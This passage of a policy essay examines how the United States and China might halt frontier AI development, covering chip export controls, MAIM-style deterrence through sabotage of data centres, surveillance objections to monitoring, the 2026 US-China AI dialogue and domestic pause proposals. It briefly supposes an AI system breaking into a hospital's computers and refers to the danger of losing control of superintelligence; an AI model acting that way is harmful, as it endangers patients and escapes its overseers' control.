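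Beijing also has to believe that Washington would lift the controls if China complied, and American officials have given it reason for doubt. The Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said of the AI race in November, "We must stay ahead", according to Frudd (2026), in *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*. If the controls are meant to keep America ahead, Chinese compliance would give Washington no reason to lift them. Washington announced its restrictions on rented chips on 16 November, three days before President Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* describes the restrictions as a source of fresh friction. Outsiders cannot tell whether Beijing took them as pressure to negotiate or as proof that negotiation is pointless.

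The offer also becomes less valuable as China makes more chips of its own. Bessent said Chinese companies had ordered few H200s while they built up their own supply, though he thought they were many years behind (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Trump said he wanted to sell China only older chips and could accept selling none, but added, "if we're not going to sell them, they'll make them themselves".

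Chips would be a risky reward for joining a halt, because a project could use them for the training the halt forbids. The United States would have to send them only to monitored data centres, or offer something else, such as lower tariffs. Kokotajlo's list of useful early policies includes "enforcing or repealing export controls", so his group may not have decided which would help more.

### Force as the last resort

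A government that cannot persuade a rival to stop might threaten to destroy its data centres. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a form of deterrence called mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). A state that tried to gain a decisive lead in AI would expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt, first with cyberattacks and, if those failed, with attacks on the data centres themselves. They thought this expectation would discourage states from trying, even without a treaty. Mowshowitz calls Plan A's mutually assured compute destruction a version of MAIM, but in Plan A both governments agree to be vulnerable.

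One weakness in the comparison with nuclear deterrence is detection. Radar can detect missiles, and both sides know that it can, but the critic of Plan A points out that no instrument detects a dangerous AI project with the same certainty. Because governments would depend on experts who are known for disagreeing, they might strike a harmless project or miss a dangerous one. A numerical limit on training would give governments a clearer signal, but only if inspectors could tell when a project had passed it.

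A government might also destroy data centres for reasons unrelated to safety. If China's economy depended less on AI chips than America's, Beijing could gain an advantage by destroying both countries' chips. Each government must also consider who will lead the other in ten years. The critic suggests that Beijing would hesitate to give such power to a future American president who might be unstable.

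Friedman argues that vulnerable data centres could encourage a first strike. Nuclear deterrence is fairly stable because enough weapons would survive an attack to retaliate. A data centre within enemy range would not survive, so in a crisis or a false alarm its owner might rush to use it or move the hardware before losing it. The constant contact between officials that Kokotajlo imagines would reduce the risk of a mistake but not the incentive to act first.

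Force also works only against known sites, so a strike could remove most of a country's compute but would miss any hidden clusters. The threat of a strike is most believable against a small country that can do little to retaliate. An attack on the United States or China, which have the largest projects, could start a nuclear war, so each might doubt that the other would carry it out.

### The surveillance objection

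Some people oppose Plan A because they fear what governments would do with the monitoring equipment. Data centres would give inspectors physical access to the text that goes into and out of AI models. The plan provides for "zero data retention", which means companies do not store users' conversations. One critic says it guarantees this for only 100,000 H100-equivalents worldwide, with weaker privacy for another 100 million and none for up to 100 billion. At those limits, about one chip in a million would offer full privacy. The critic thinks most business, engineering and politics will depend on AI by then, so a government with this access could read almost anything.

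The AI Futures Project member replied that Plan A would still work with much more private use, and that surveillance would probably be worse without a deal, since fewer companies would control the best AI and the public would know less about it. Another commenter, who prefers a complete shutdown, argued that any plan that spreads power has a similar version without the protections, and that the governments in charge would prefer that version.

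Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten argues that Plan A's rules for chips would be ordinary regulation, like the American controls on addictive medicines. Under those controls, a month's supply of Xanax still costs only about $14, though they cause extra paperwork, missed prescriptions and occasional shortages. He guesses that Plan A would move the chip industry from about the 50th to the 95th percentile of American industries in how strictly it is regulated. He concedes that a possible tax on consumer hardware and the ban on new open-weight models would be real drawbacks.

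He adds that people already accept a good deal of monitoring. Banks report suspicious payments, and the January 2026 export rules require chip sellers to check their customers. At OpenAI, about a dozen employees discussed whether to tell the police about a user who later killed eight people in Canada.

The comparison with medicines works well for factories, data centres and sales records, but less well for the contents of conversations, because a prescription database records which pills a patient gets but not what the patient says or thinks. Existing monitoring by companies also doesn't make it safe to give governments more power to monitor people. The objection applies mainly to plans that keep AI running under inspection. Krueger's proposal to destroy the chips would leave few conversations with AI to read. MIRI's proposed research ban would intrude less on the public, but it would intrude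 seriously on the researchers whom governments monitored.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The US and Chinese governments have agreed to talk about AI, but not to limit it. They held a first AI dialogue in September 2026, while Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). After Xi visited Washington that month, they announced a regular dialogue that would meet by November. The US calls it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using the Trump administration's preferred name for AI (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). China's foreign ministry confirmed the talks and a channel for reporting AI incidents (Mint, *US-China AI hotline*).

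The incident channel could help if an AI system broke into a hospital's computers and the other government suspected an attack. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each country would first have to require its own companies to report serious incidents, and that the two would then have to agree which ones to pass on. These reports could help a later halt by giving officials practice in exchanging sensitive facts, but they don't limit anyone's AI training. McGuire thought the modest results of the September summit might already be close to the most the relationship could support.

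On 10 November Bessent said he also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen nine days later. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI should not act alone in major military operations. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. Neither government has explained how anyone would check compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, and they have yet to decide which operations count as major.

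On 20 November Trump said that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails", because superintelligence "may be too super". WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers little results* (2026) notes that he did not say what the guardrails would be or when the two countries would negotiate them. The announcement was still a change, since Trump had argued that regulation would help China win. But he has not accepted a slowdown. At the Shenzhen summit he said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" the technology. He later told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations", but not if they would destroy trillions of dollars of value, according to Frudd.

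A halt would destroy a lot of that value, at least for the companies that make and use AI chips. The guardrails might reduce the danger from careless military use or a misunderstood cyberattack, but neither government has described anything that would lower the maximum computing power an AI project could obtain. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December and could agree on more there.

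### Stopping projects inside the United States

The American government could halt the largest projects without Beijing's consent, since most of them are under its jurisdiction. Kokotajlo now thinks it should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match the rules. He argues that Chinese developers rely heavily on American progress, so slowing American laboratories would slow Chinese ones too, at least by leaving them fewer new models to distil. But Chinese developers would keep closing the gap, and Scher and colleagues expected China to catch up about six months after the United States paused alone.

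As one of several first steps, Kokotajlo proposes requiring AI companies to use 80% of their compute to serve customers, leaving 20% for research and development. A company with a million H100-equivalents would keep 200,000 for research, enough for about 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP in a year. The rule would slow a race, but by itself it would not stop anyone from training a system that requires 10^27 FLOP.

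Trump is moving away from a halt. On 20 November he promised to keep promoting data centres in the United States, although in the midterm elections voters from both parties had opposed unlimited construction. He also said he would not allow American companies to build data centres abroad, which would rule out Plan A's sites in Mongolia. Local opposition can delay new sites, but existing chips would keep running.

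Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, has called on Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, saying "it can't wait until 2027". She made the call while sharing an essay on the danger of losing control of superintelligence, which Alexandr Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, published on 22 November. A law imposing a pause would probably need the president's signature, or a two-thirds vote in both houses to override his veto, and companies could still challenge it in court.
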